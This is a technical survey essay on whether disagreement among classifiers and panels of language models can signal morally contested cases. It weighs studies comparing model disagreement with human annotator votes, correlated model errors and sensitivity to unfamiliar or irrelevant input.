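*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes a family of models with one output per annotator. Their main weakness is that many annotators label very little. In a second dataset that Davani and colleagues used, on emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and six had fewer than 100. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models the groups, which gives each output more labels to learn from. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a competition, reported in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), with separate tasks for predicting the spread of votes and predicting each annotator's label. At least two teams predicted the individual labels and added them up to get the spread. The tasks involved irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, but no moral judgments.

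In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to predict the share of annotators who chose a label. They used Davani and colleagues' two datasets and a third in which people compared chatbot answers. The better small model's correlation with annotators' disagreement was 0.55 for hate speech and between 0.29 and 0.53 for three emotion tasks. These correlations beat those of every large language model they prompted, including ones with 671 billion weights. But for the chatbot answers the small model's correlation was 0.02, while the best large model reached 0.23. Training on thousands of human votes evidently helped a lot with some kinds of judgment and not at all with another, so a designer can't assume it will work for moral cases without testing it.

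Inoshita and Ueno (2026) report a result less favourable to the remedy in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. They drew 30 final layers from an approximate Bayesian posterior for the emotion data and trained them on the full spread of votes. Within-model uncertainty had a correlation of 0.49 with annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble of five. When they trained the same systems on majority labels, the correlations were higher, at 0.56 and 0.36. The correlations compare 23 emotions, not individual comments, and the confidence intervals are very wide, so this is weak evidence that the votes did harm and no evidence that they helped.

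Both studies also show why a calibration check cannot replace this kind of test. Suppose 60% of people choose one verdict and a model predicts it with 100% confidence. As Ni and colleagues point out, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated against the majority label, but we can't learn anything from it about the other 40%. In Inoshita and Ueno's experiment, the predictions closest to the annotators' votes had a calibration error of 0.19 against the majority label, while the best-calibrated model had an error of 0.06.

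*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses two ensembles. One trains on ordinary labels, and its members' disagreement measures between-model uncertainty. The other starts from the same weights, continues training on experts' graded labels, and measures ambiguity in the cases. This looks well suited to moral cases, because the letters and the teenager's messages need different detectors. It roughly doubles the number of models to maintain and still requires several judgments per case.

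### Whether human division is the right standard

All of these tests try to detect division among people, but the votes that measure it are imperfect, partly because some are careless. One safeguard is to require at least two dissenters, as Ni and colleagues did when they selected highly disputed examples. If each of five annotators slips 2% of the time, a case on which they all agree will show at least one apparent dissenter 10% of the time, but at least two only 0.4% of the time. However, the rule would also miss about three quarters of the cases on which people really split 80 to 20.

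Asking annotators for more than a verdict works better. For one dataset in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid, which helped to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. For a moral case, the explanations would also show when people had assumed different facts. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses labels from annotators who could say they were unsure, so it can distinguish an image that confident annotators disagree about from one that most annotators can't identify.

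Certainty seems to matter for moral judgments too. In the dilemmas that Chen and colleagues collected, the majority was usually more certain than the minority when fewer than about 30% of people dissented. Closer to an even split, either side could be more certain. A 75–25 vote may therefore include some dissenters who were unsure, and a designer might want to give the dissent less weight than the count suggests.

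Another problem with votes on a public forum is that people can see earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues counted upvotes on comments, so a popular early comment could gather votes that a later one had no chance to get. Some of their 95% majorities might have been smaller if everyone had judged alone.

A more serious objection is that the majority may be wrong. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) reports that academic philosophers relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three parts of ETHICS that represent moral theories. They found that a considerable share of the prompts or labels were poor. Many of their complaints were about how the dataset represented the theories. For instance, it tested utilitarianism by asking how pleasant a scenario was, which fits only one version of the theory. The philosophers did not relabel the Reddit posts, and it is disputed whether philosophers judge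 particular cases better than other people do. But their findings show that agreement among crowd workers does not guarantee a good label.

The choice of annotators also affects which cases look clear. When workers in India relabelled the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. In other areas, annotators plainly differ over values. Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. If activists make up 5% of the annotators and all of them dissent on a case, the case will still look clear and their dissent will look like noise.

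Disagreement among people is still the right standard for keeping a system from taking sides in a dispute, whether or not the majority is correct. It is a poor standard for finding cases where the right answer is hard to know, because people can be unanimous and wrong. A score that predicted votes perfectly would treat all of those mistakes as clear cases. To look for such mistakes, a designer could take a sample of unanimous cases, ask the people the verdict would affect for the best argument against it, and see whether new annotators who read that argument still agree.

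## Testing disagreement among large language models on moral questions

If several classifiers disagree about the dead writer's letters, a designer can search their training labels to find out why. Disagreement among language models from different companies is harder to interpret because the designer usually can't see their training data. The models may disagree because the moral question is open, because one weak model misread the case, or because the companies' policies differ.

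The models may share mistakes because the companies' training texts overlap, but the overlap could also help. An ensemble trained only on the letters cases has to extrapolate to the century-old ones. But most language models were probably trained on texts about Kafka's papers, and published arguments on both sides are a sign that a question is contested.

### An early survey of 28 models

In 2023, Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Three annotators checked each clear scenario to confirm that one action was preferable. Each ambiguous scenario offered two unattractive actions, but the researchers didn't measure how people split between them.

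Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and had no strong preference in the ambiguous ones. But seven models usually favoured one action by about 80 to 20 even in the ambiguous scenarios. Four of these (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to favour the same actions, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four preferred refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life, so a panel of those four would not have flagged a question about assisted suicide.

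In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), Shi and Scherrer describe a clear scenario in which a basketball player could pretend to be fouled. Of the full set of 28 models, 11 chose to pretend. Shi and Scherrer suspect that the training text contains many examples of people cheating in small ways at games. A large, mixed panel would therefore have flagged this easy case, while a small panel of the strongest models would have missed a hard one.

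Scherrer and colleagues suggested that the four models shared views because they had been tuned on human preferences. The open models in the survey had been tuned only on academic tasks and behaved differently, which fits this explanation. But the two groups also differed in size and training text. These models are now obsolete, and nobody has settled whether the tuning caused the agreement.

### Texts that divide people

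The best evidence in favour of panels comes from a task only loosely related to morality. Political scientists often classify texts using a codebook, a written set of definitions, to decide, for example, whether a speech is about taxes. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated one such task from each of 14 published studies. All three classified 100 randomly drawn texts per study, working separately and without discussing difficult texts. They gave the same texts and codebook to 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

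Disagreement among the models was 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| | Coders unanimous | Coders split | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which coders agreed more reliably | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.175 (0.120 to 0.229) |
| Seven tasks on which they agreed less reliably | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.154 (0.091 to 0.217) |

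The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the coders, though the amount was still modest. With 13 models, one dissenter gives a score of 0.14 and two give 0.26, so the average for a divisive text is close to the score for an 11–2 vote. That average could also come from a mixture of unanimous and nearly even votes, so a designer can't work out from the averages how many divisive texts a given threshold would catch. The true contrast may be larger than the one in the table, because three coders are too few to reveal every divisive text and some texts in the "unanimous" column probably belong in the other one.

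Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States. For each study, the workers coded the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. On the same scale, the workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher for the texts on which the models agreed least. This test resembles how a system would use a flag, because the models' disagreement selected the texts and new people then judged them. The test probably makes the flag look more useful than it would be in practice, because it left out all the texts in between.

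Clearer rules reduced the disagreement. In one task, coders had agreed poorly on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After they rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases, α among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an α of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

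This is good evidence that people and models were confused by the same unclear rule. But although a researcher is entitled to define "domestic politics" for a study, a definition can't settle a moral question. If a codebook counted any reading of private letters without permission as "wrong", people and models would agree on how it classifies reading the dead writer's letters, but they could still disagree about whether reading them is wrong.

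Only one of the 14 concepts, "moral rhetoric", concerned morality, and it required coders to recognise moral language, not to judge anyone's conduct. The coders' agreement rate implies that they split on about 23 of its 100 texts. The results were less encouraging on a similar task in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025). Models agreed with one another more often on passages that moralised (43%) than on the contrasting passages (24%), while people agreed less often on the moralising passages (22%) than on the contrasting ones (57%). The models seemed to rely on surface cues where people picked up subtler ones. The texts that divide models can therefore differ from those that divide people, even on the same task.

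### Requests that expose gaps in written rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, came closer to moral questions by generating over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. One was for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about teenage shoplifters. They scored twelve models' answers by how strongly each favoured either value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

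Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes the rules it trains its models to follow. On requests where these five disagreed strongly, a check against the rules found a problem with all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed little. Zhang and colleagues read such requests and found rules that contradicted each other or were open to several interpretations.

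This supports using a panel to find gaps in a company's rules, but it is weaker support for using one to find contested cases. Three language models did the checking, including one of the five under test, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. No people voted on the requests. A rule can also be clear about something that divides people. If a company's rules plainly forbid helping a parent read a teenager's messages, its models may all refuse, and the panel's results won't show that many parents would object.

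### Five models and 100 moral scenarios

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five recent models, each from a different company. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless violations of taboos, and current disputes such as gene editing. Each model answered each scenario three times, and its most common answer counted as its verdict. The models were unanimous on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance (α = 0.08).

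Madur sorted the scenarios by whether the models agreed, and no people rated them. As Madur points out, this sorting guaranteed perfect agreement on the 79. The results therefore don't show that the models agreed on easy questions and disagreed on hard ones.

The low figure for the other 21 scenarios also results mostly from the sorting. Each has at least one dissenter, so the models must have split 4–1 or 3–2. Five models make ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. Even if every split had been 4–1, α could not have exceeded about 0.2. The reported average of 5.4 agreeing pairs implies about fifteen 4–1 splits and six 3–2 splits. On most of the disputed scenarios, then, a single model disagreed with the other four, which is less disagreement than "near chance" suggests.

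Madur notes that the disputed scenarios were mostly ones that philosophers also dispute, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley or torturing someone to find a bomb. This is mildly encouraging. However, a designer needs to know how many of the 79 scenarios were contested, and the only way to find out is to ask people. The models may also have agreed on some famous cases because the standard answer was in all their training data.

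Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7, while four of the 79 unanimous scenarios each had one model disagree. Regression to the mean could account for part of this. A scenario that was disputed only because one model gave an unusual answer would probably look less disputed in any second test, and a unanimous scenario can only lose agreement. Over all the scenarios, α barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79. But the reasoning mode did change which scenarios split the panel, so a designer should set the threshold in the same mode the system will use.

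### Comparing a panel with human votes

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did compare models with people in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the study of 1,618 real-life dilemmas mentioned earlier. The dilemmas came from the same Reddit forum as several other datasets and had an average of 32 human verdicts each. The researchers had a language model retell the original posts to make them harder for models to recall, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never identified as coming from the forum.

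They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The score was the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. They also scored a panel, in which each answer came from one of the ten models picked at random. The panel had the smallest average gap, 0.22, while the individual models ranged from 0.23 to 0.34. The panel's gap rose to 0.29 at the setting that makes a model's answers least random, so part of its success came from randomness within each model.

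On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the panel's gap was about 0.3. A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly divided dilemma would have a gap of 0.5. A gap of 0.3 corresponds to an 80–20 vote, so the panel was divided, but far less than people were. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often defaulted to one verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

The overall average gap of 0.22 is only slightly better than two simple programs would achieve. The dilemmas were spread about evenly from 50% to 100% agreement, so a program that always predicted an even split would have an average gap of about 0.25, as would one that always predicted the majority's verdict with certainty.

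But a system that decides when to abstain only needs to give contested cases higher scores than clear ones, even if its scores don't match the human vote. The gap is a poor measure of whether it ranks them this way. The table compares imaginary panels on two dilemmas, one where people split 95 to 5 and one where they split evenly.

| Imaginary panel | Vote on the clear case | Vote on the even split | Gap on the clear case | Gap on the even split | Can it tell them apart? |
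|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but sensitive | 98–2 | 80–20 | 0.03 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Always somewhat divided | 70–30 | 70–30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |
| Always evenly divided | 50–50 | 50–50 | 0.45 | 0 | No |
| Always unanimous | 100–0 | 100–0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | No |

The first panel has a larger gap on the even split than the second and third, but it is the only one that would be useful for abstaining, because a designer could set the threshold at 10% dissent and catch the contested case. The average gaps reported for the real panel don't show which of these panels it most resembles. The study is therefore strong evidence against using a panel's vote to predict the human vote, but only weak evidence against using it to flag contested cases.

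Russo and colleagues also made the models' answers much more varied by giving each request a different set of values to consider, drawn from the reasons people had given on similar topics. The average gap fell to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The models could evidently reach the other verdict when prompted to weigh other considerations. By default they used a narrow set of values, with ten, led by autonomy and care, making up 81.6% of those in their explanations. People's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of those in people's explanations. Because the values in the prompts came from comments in the same dataset, the method may work less well on new kinds of dilemma.

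### Agreement on reasons

Models that give the same verdict for different reasons might disagree on a new case, as the harm and permission functions do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for their reasons as well as their verdicts. They chose 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, and three annotators from a pool of five judged each one. Seven models, including three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), judged the same items.

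Pairs of leading models agreed on verdicts 91.2% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. The difference between models and annotators was larger for reasons. For some items, annotators and models could select several principles from a list that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The overlap between two selections is the number of principles they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. For the other items, each annotator or model chose a single reason, and the score is the share of pairs that chose the same one.

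| Type of item | Between annotators | Between leading models | Between annotators and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral cases: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses for neglecting a duty: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Excuses for neglecting a duty: what is wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Claims about what someone deserves: reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

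The leading models agreed with one another more than the annotators did on every type of item, and agreement between models and annotators was lowest. In one item, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but most of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. The models also selected promise-keeping much less often than people did. A panel of models with that tendency might agree too readily about a case that depends on a promise to a dead friend.

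A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so this doesn't prove that the leading models apply the same principles. There were also few annotators, all from similar Central European backgrounds. A wider group would probably have agreed even less. Still, the results suggest that three leading models from three companies may provide much less variety than one would expect from three models.

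Adding different kinds of model to a panel could help. All the annotators accepted a salesman's claim that he deserved a customer's recommendation because he had sold the customer a good truck. The leading models and Google's open Gemma models rejected it, so a panel of those models would have agreed on a verdict that no annotator shared. Machidon and colleagues also tested two models adapted for Slovene, which were more accepting of the claim and would have created some disagreement. However, the four open models agreed with one another less than people did about excuses and what people deserve, and they matched the annotators' verdicts less often than the leading models did, so some of the variety they add is likely to be error.

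### Uncertainty within one model

The models' confidence probably can't make up for this lack of variety, because language models tend to be too decisive about moral questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their preferences on the Moral Machine dilemmas as almost deterministic, whereas people's are graded.

Kwon and colleagues measured the confidence of 32 open models on 9,000 of these dilemmas, each varying one factor, such as the number of people or their age. Confidence depended more on which model was answering than on which factor varied. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, and most Llama models were not. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models, however, were about equally confident on both.

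A panel's average confidence could therefore depend more on which models are in it than on the case. A better score would compare each model's confidence with its usual confidence. If a model that typically gives its verdict a probability of 0.95 gives only 0.75 on the teenager's messages, that drop is more informative than a 0.75 from a model that is always that unsure.

The dropout experiment mentioned earlier brought 24 of the 32 models closer to people's preferences at the higher dropout setting. But Kwon and colleagues measured closeness by nine average preferences, such as how much age affects the choice, rather than by votes on individual dilemmas. A model could match all nine averages and still be uncertain about dilemmas on which most people agree.

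Their "mutual information" measures how much a model's choice depends on the scenario, so it also differs from the between-model uncertainty defined earlier. It is zero if the model gives the same probabilities in every scenario, and 1 bit if the model confidently picks the first option in half the scenarios and the second in the rest. Its rise under dropout is therefore not evidence that repeated runs disagreed about the hard dilemmas.

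Another approach is to ask a model what proportion of people would give each answer. Ni and colleagues compared this with asking a model ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. On the examples that most divided annotators, asking for the proportion gave a better estimate in 98% of their comparisons. None of the tasks involved moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to them. But the method takes little compute, and it doesn't assume that models disagree on the same questions as people.

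To test whether reasoning helps, the same study compared chat-tuned models with models built on the same base but trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the most divisive examples, the reasoning-trained model did better in only 18% of the comparisons. Prompting the chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70%, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which two such models differed, the reasoning-trained one usually treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people's backgrounds differ.

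### Why the results differ

These studies conflict partly because their tasks differ. In the political science studies, people and models applied the same written definitions, so an unclear definition could lead both to make mistakes. People who judge a dilemma on Reddit also draw on their own values and experience. Language models are trained on text about those values, but by default their answers seem to express only a few of them.

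The two studies also used different tests. Nakamura and colleagues asked whether models disagreed more on texts that divided people, while Russo and colleagues asked whether models disagreed as much as people did. The political science panel might have done badly on the second test. Its average disagreement on divisive texts was close to an 11–2 vote, or 15% dissent, although one coder in three had dissented. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a panel can disagree more on contested cases than on clear ones and still disagree far too little on both.

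The choice of models also matters. The 13 models in the political science study included several small ones, and weaker models may make more mistakes on difficult texts. A designer can check whether the flag depends on these mistakes by removing the weakest models and repeating the test. If the flag stops working, it was detecting texts that are hard for weak models, and it may fail again when the designer upgrades the panel.

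Tuning is the least certain explanation. Scherrer and colleagues suspected tuning on human preferences, but Ni and colleagues found that chat models tuned this way predicted disagreement better than models trained on checkable answers. Both kinds of training reward a model for settling on one answer, so both could plausibly make a panel too unanimous. To test this, researchers would have to tune copies of one model in different ways and compare their disagreement on the same dilemmas.

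A designer can test the panel directly on 200 dilemmas that many people have judged independently, half with nearly unanimous judgments and half with a nearly even split. Each model gives a verdict and estimates how people would divide. The designer can then use AUROC to compare how well the panel's disagreement and the best single model's estimate separate the two kinds of dilemma. This checks whether the extra models improve accuracy enough to justify running them. With 100 dilemmas of each kind, an AUROC near 70% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

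## Separating moral difficulty from unfamiliarity

Suppose a panel of models separates those 200 dilemmas with an AUROC of 80%. This would show that the models disagree more about dilemmas that divide people, but not why. Those dilemmas may also be less like the training data, and the models may disagree for that reason alone. If so, the system will flag easy cases in unfamiliar forms and miss ordinary cases that divide people.

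### The argument from precedent

The best argument for using disagreement among models compares it with a legal dispute that no earlier decision covers. In 1928 the US Supreme Court considered whether tapping a bootlegger's telephone counted as a search. Earlier decisions had protected homes and sealed letters, where officers had to enter or open something to learn what was private. The wiretap invaded the man's privacy, but nobody entered his property. The Court ruled five to four that this was not a search, and abandoned that rule in 1967.

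Two models trained on the earlier decisions could have disagreed about the wiretap, one relying on physical intrusion and the other on privacy. Precedent didn't settle the case, so the judges had to think about what the protection was for. On this argument, a moral case that past judgments don't settle deserves the same fresh thought.

The example also suggests that unfamiliar cases might often be hard because considerations that support the same answer in ordinary life can support different answers in unusual situations. A score that detected only unfamiliarity could then still be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar and 30 of those are hard, while 45 of the 900 familiar cases are hard. If the system flags every unfamiliar case, 30% of its flags will be correct, compared with 7.5% if it flagged cases at random. But it will miss 60% of the hard cases, and a simple measure of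 distance from the training data could detect unfamiliarity without an ensemble.

The comparison with courts is imperfect because immaterial facts can make models disagree. Lawyers call a new fact material if it bears on the reasons behind earlier decisions. No court had ruled on the theft of an electric scooter before the first one was stolen, but no judge would have struggled to call it theft, because the type of vehicle was immaterial. Disagreement among models is therefore a reason to ask a person, who can often see at once that a new detail doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the case is hard.

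### The argument from training

The opposing argument is that disagreement depends on the models as much as on the case. A designer can make models disagree without changing the moral question, either by changing the training data or by using a method such as DivDis, with which Lee and colleagues found alternatives that an ordinary ensemble missed. Odd wording can therefore raise disagreement about an easy case, and a bias that all the models share can make them agree about a grave one.

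Disagreement among models can be evidence that a question is contested, even though it depends on their training. Human disagreement also depends on who is asked and how they grew up, yet a split vote is still such evidence. How often the two errors happen matters more than this dependence.

### False alarms

In a false alarm, models disagree about a clear case because of its form. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, measured how easily irrelevant material changes a model's verdict. Before each moral question, they placed a short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They usually tried to choose stories with no bearing on the question. They left out stories that taught a moral lesson or described events serious enough to excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

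Four models answered the clear and ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. One clear scenario offered a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Adding unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. In the clear scenarios, these stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing that action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so this model may simply perform worse with extra text.

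In a separate test on 500 everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 points. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on those situations or on 250 Reddit dilemmas. The other three models had only three or four billion weights, so the largest effects may not apply to today's leading models.

The study measured changes within each model, but these cause disagreement between models if some change more than others. Suppose two models both give helping the victim a probability of 0.95, and a story about a foul smell lowers one model's probability to 0.65. Between-model uncertainty rises from zero to 0.11 bits, although the moral question is the same. If the story lowered both probabilities to 0.65, the models would still agree, so measuring disagreement would not reveal that something irrelevant had affected them.

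Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute what is morally irrelevant. Human reviewers, too, may be affected by distractions. The study drew on psychological experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and noise made them less so, although critics question those experiments.

### Disagreement far from the training data

Models do not necessarily disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, although engineers often expect them to because the training data constrain them less there. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) showed that this is true even with exact Bayesian calculations. In its thought experiment, a system has only two candidate functions, which differ on every input. Once the data rule one out, the system has no uncertainty about any input, however unfamiliar. Similarly, a moral system with only two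 candidate principles could become certain about every future case after a few labels.

Their calculations for very wide networks showed that the result depends on the prior. If the prior treats nearby inputs as similar and distant ones as unrelated, uncertainty is low near the training examples and high elsewhere. Common network designs don't guarantee this pattern. In a test on handwritten digits, the most uncertain ordinary digit had a much higher uncertainty score than the least uncertain picture of clothing.

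D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off between learning well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted two models to data with a repeating pattern. The model with repetition built into its prior had about half the test error of the other (0.014 versus 0.029), but it also remained confident far from the data. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be desirable in moral cases. A model that has learned what snooping is should recognise it when it is described in technical jargon, and several such models should agree. But they would also agree if they had all learned the same wrong rule.

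Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five networks trained on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. The test included nine collections of unfamiliar images, ranging from plants and animals to medical scans and random noise. Mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an average AUROC of 83.5%. The entropy of a single network's prediction did better, at 86.0%, and averaging the entropies of all five networks' predictions raised this to 88.1%.

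They explain that each network was already unsure about most unfamiliar images, which left little room for confident disagreement. The exception was a collection of images chosen because a similar network had been confidently wrong about them, and mutual information did best there. The case of the dead writer's letters may resemble those images more than the others, because a model that relies on harm and one that relies on permission can both be confident.

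An AUROC of 83.5% still means disagreement rose considerably with unfamiliarity. In Singh and Pakrashi's tests, a flag based on disagreement reached only 57% and 67% for images that divided people. The comparison is rough because the networks, images and scores all differed, but it suggests disagreement may detect unfamiliarity better than it detects division among people.

More training data can make between-model uncertainty a weaker sign of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a Bayesian final layer to recognise three kinds of image. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. With unlimited familiar data, between-model uncertainty would disappear even though unfamiliar images would still exist.

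By contrast, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding ordinary scores when networks were trained on at most 5,000 images. The two results are compatible. Disagreement may be more informative for a designer with a few thousand moral labels than for one with a million, although a language model's pretraining makes it hard to say how much data it has really seen.

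### Misses

A hypothetical country's nineteenth-century records contain only approval of husbands opening their wives' letters. Developers train an ensemble on 10,000 judgments from these records, including 500 about this practice, all labelled "acceptable". Later generations condemn the practice.

A function that classified the practice as wrong would contradict 5% of the labels, so a tolerance of 2% excludes it from the near-optimal set. If every model must stay within that tolerance, no random seed or method of training models to differ can produce such a function. The models will agree with high confidence, and total uncertainty will also be low. Collecting more judgments from the same records would only make the models more confident.

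A panel of language models draws on a wider range of text, but its members often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

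If there are only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the important figure is how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

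Suppose two models are each right on 90% of cases and always give one verdict with certainty. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they agree on 94% instead, κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Each model is then wrong on half of the 6% of cases where they disagree, and both are wrong on another 7%. Their disagreement exposes only three of every ten errors each model makes, compared with nine of every ten if their errors were independent.

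Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. These models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same kind of problem in a test of legal knowledge. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

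Shared errors cause fewer wrong answers under a rule that requires unanimity than under a majority vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6% of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. However, one weak model can break unanimity, so such a system might refer a very large share of cases to people.

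These questions also had known answers, and the models had learned from text that often contained them. The husbands' case is worse because later generations reject the labels themselves. A different kind of model can expose some ordinary errors. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to larger networks, the models began to disagree on some medical images that every smaller network had misclassified. But a larger network trained on the husbands' records would learn the same approval.

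Some evidence suggests that language models share moral views in this way. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models' answers were more uniform and generally more permissive. Larger and multilingual models were not noticeably better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging, because larger and instruction-tuned models often matched surveys better. But models of different designs still made larger errors on certain topics, including political violence and wife-beating.

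A panel of models can even agree with each other against a clear human consensus. On 12 of the 150 passages in one part of *The Moralization Corpus*, at least 80% of people gave one classification and at least 80% of the model configurations gave the other. That is a small number of passages, and the task was only to recognise moralising language, but no measure of disagreement among those models would have reliably flagged them.

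### A test with matched cases

A test that separates moral difficulty from unfamiliarity needs cases of all four kinds in the earlier two-by-two table. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Average disagreement (invented) | Clear | Contested or otherwise hard | Effect of moral difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| **Unfamiliar** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
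| **Effect of unfamiliarity** | 0.25 | 0.27 | |

The average effect of unfamiliarity is (0.25 + 0.27)/2 = 0.26, and the average effect of moral difficulty is (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04, so this score would mostly detect unfamiliarity. If every case had its cell's average score, a threshold of 0.2 would flag all the unfamiliar cases, including the clear ones, and miss every familiar case that divides people.

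An ordinary test could confuse moral difficulty with unfamiliarity. Suppose every unfamiliar case scores higher on disagreement than every familiar one. Suppose also that a hard case scores higher than a clear one 65% of the time when both are familiar and 75% when both are unfamiliar. If the test has equal numbers of all four kinds of case, the AUROC for moral difficulty is only 60%. But if 90% of the hard cases are unfamiliar and 90% of the clear ones are familiar, the same score has an AUROC of 94%.

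To avoid this, a designer can write cases in matched sets of four. In the morally clear version, a man reads his flatmate's messages to find gossip. In the contested version, he reads them because the flatmate has stopped eating and won't say why. Each version appears once in everyday language and once in technical jargon. A different group of people should judge each description, so that nobody compares them. If people agree about the clear case in everyday language but disagree about it in jargon, the rewriting has changed more than familiarity, and the designer should discard the set.

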